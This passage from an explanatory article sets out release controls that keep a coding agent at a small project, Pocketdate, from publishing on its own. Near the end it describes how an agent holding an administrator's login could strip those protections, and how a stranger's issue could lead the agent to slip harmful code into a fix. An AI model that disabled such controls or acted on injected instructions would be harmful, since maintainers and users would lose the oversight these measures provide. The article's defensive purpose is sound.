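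GitHub advises that the person who gives an agent a task should be the first to review its work, and that whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. At Pocketdate, Rafal was both first reviewer and approver. Adding a second reviewer would mean that each fix took both volunteers' time.

Checking releases takes time. If Pocketdate published twice a week and each check took ten minutes, its maintainers would spend about 17 hours a year on checks. Clicking to approve takes seconds, so maintainers are constantly tempted to skip the check. A project with only one maintainer can't forbid people to approve their own releases, because that would block every release.

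### A safer setup for Pocketdate

Ines and Rafal can keep the agent and its Write role without letting it publish alone. They would need to change these settings:

- **Main branch:** they name themselves as owners of every file and require an owner's approval for each change. Someone other than the last person to push has to approve, and new commits cancel earlier approvals.
- **Version tags:** only people with the Maintain role or higher can create or change them.
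- **Release workflow:** only Ines and Rafal can start release.yml.
- **PyPI:** the upload job uses an environment with both maintainers as reviewers, and neither can approve a run they started. They turn off the administrators' bypass and enter the environment's name at PyPI.
- **npm:** the trusted publisher can only stage releases, and the package no longer accepts tokens.
- **Agent:** it uses its own account, with a token that can't change workflow files.

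The next leap-year fix would then take a few more steps. The agent writes it, Rafal reviews and merges it, and Ines pushes the tag. Rafal approves the upload to PyPI, and either he or Ines uses a security key to approve the staged version at npm. If Rafal is on holiday, the PyPI release waits until he comes back or Ines changes the rule.

GitHub would reject any version tag the agent pushed. The agent also couldn't start release.yml, edit it or approve the upload. Several of these controls overlap, so one mistake in the settings would not let the agent publish.

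The maintainers' logins are the main weakness. Both maintainers are administrators, so an agent running on Rafal's laptop with his GitHub login could remove most of these protections before pushing a tag. Rafal should give any local agent a separate token with fewer rights. If he forgot, the npm edition would be safer than the Python one, because npm would still require a second factor that his GitHub login can't provide.

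Ines and Rafal would still rely on GitHub and the registries to enforce the rules, and on the build tools and dependencies not to add anything harmful. Above all, they would have to trust their own reading of the code. If a stranger's issue led the agent to add a few harmful lines to a fix and Rafal missed them, Ines would tag the release, both maintainers would approve it in good faith, and the lines would reach users.
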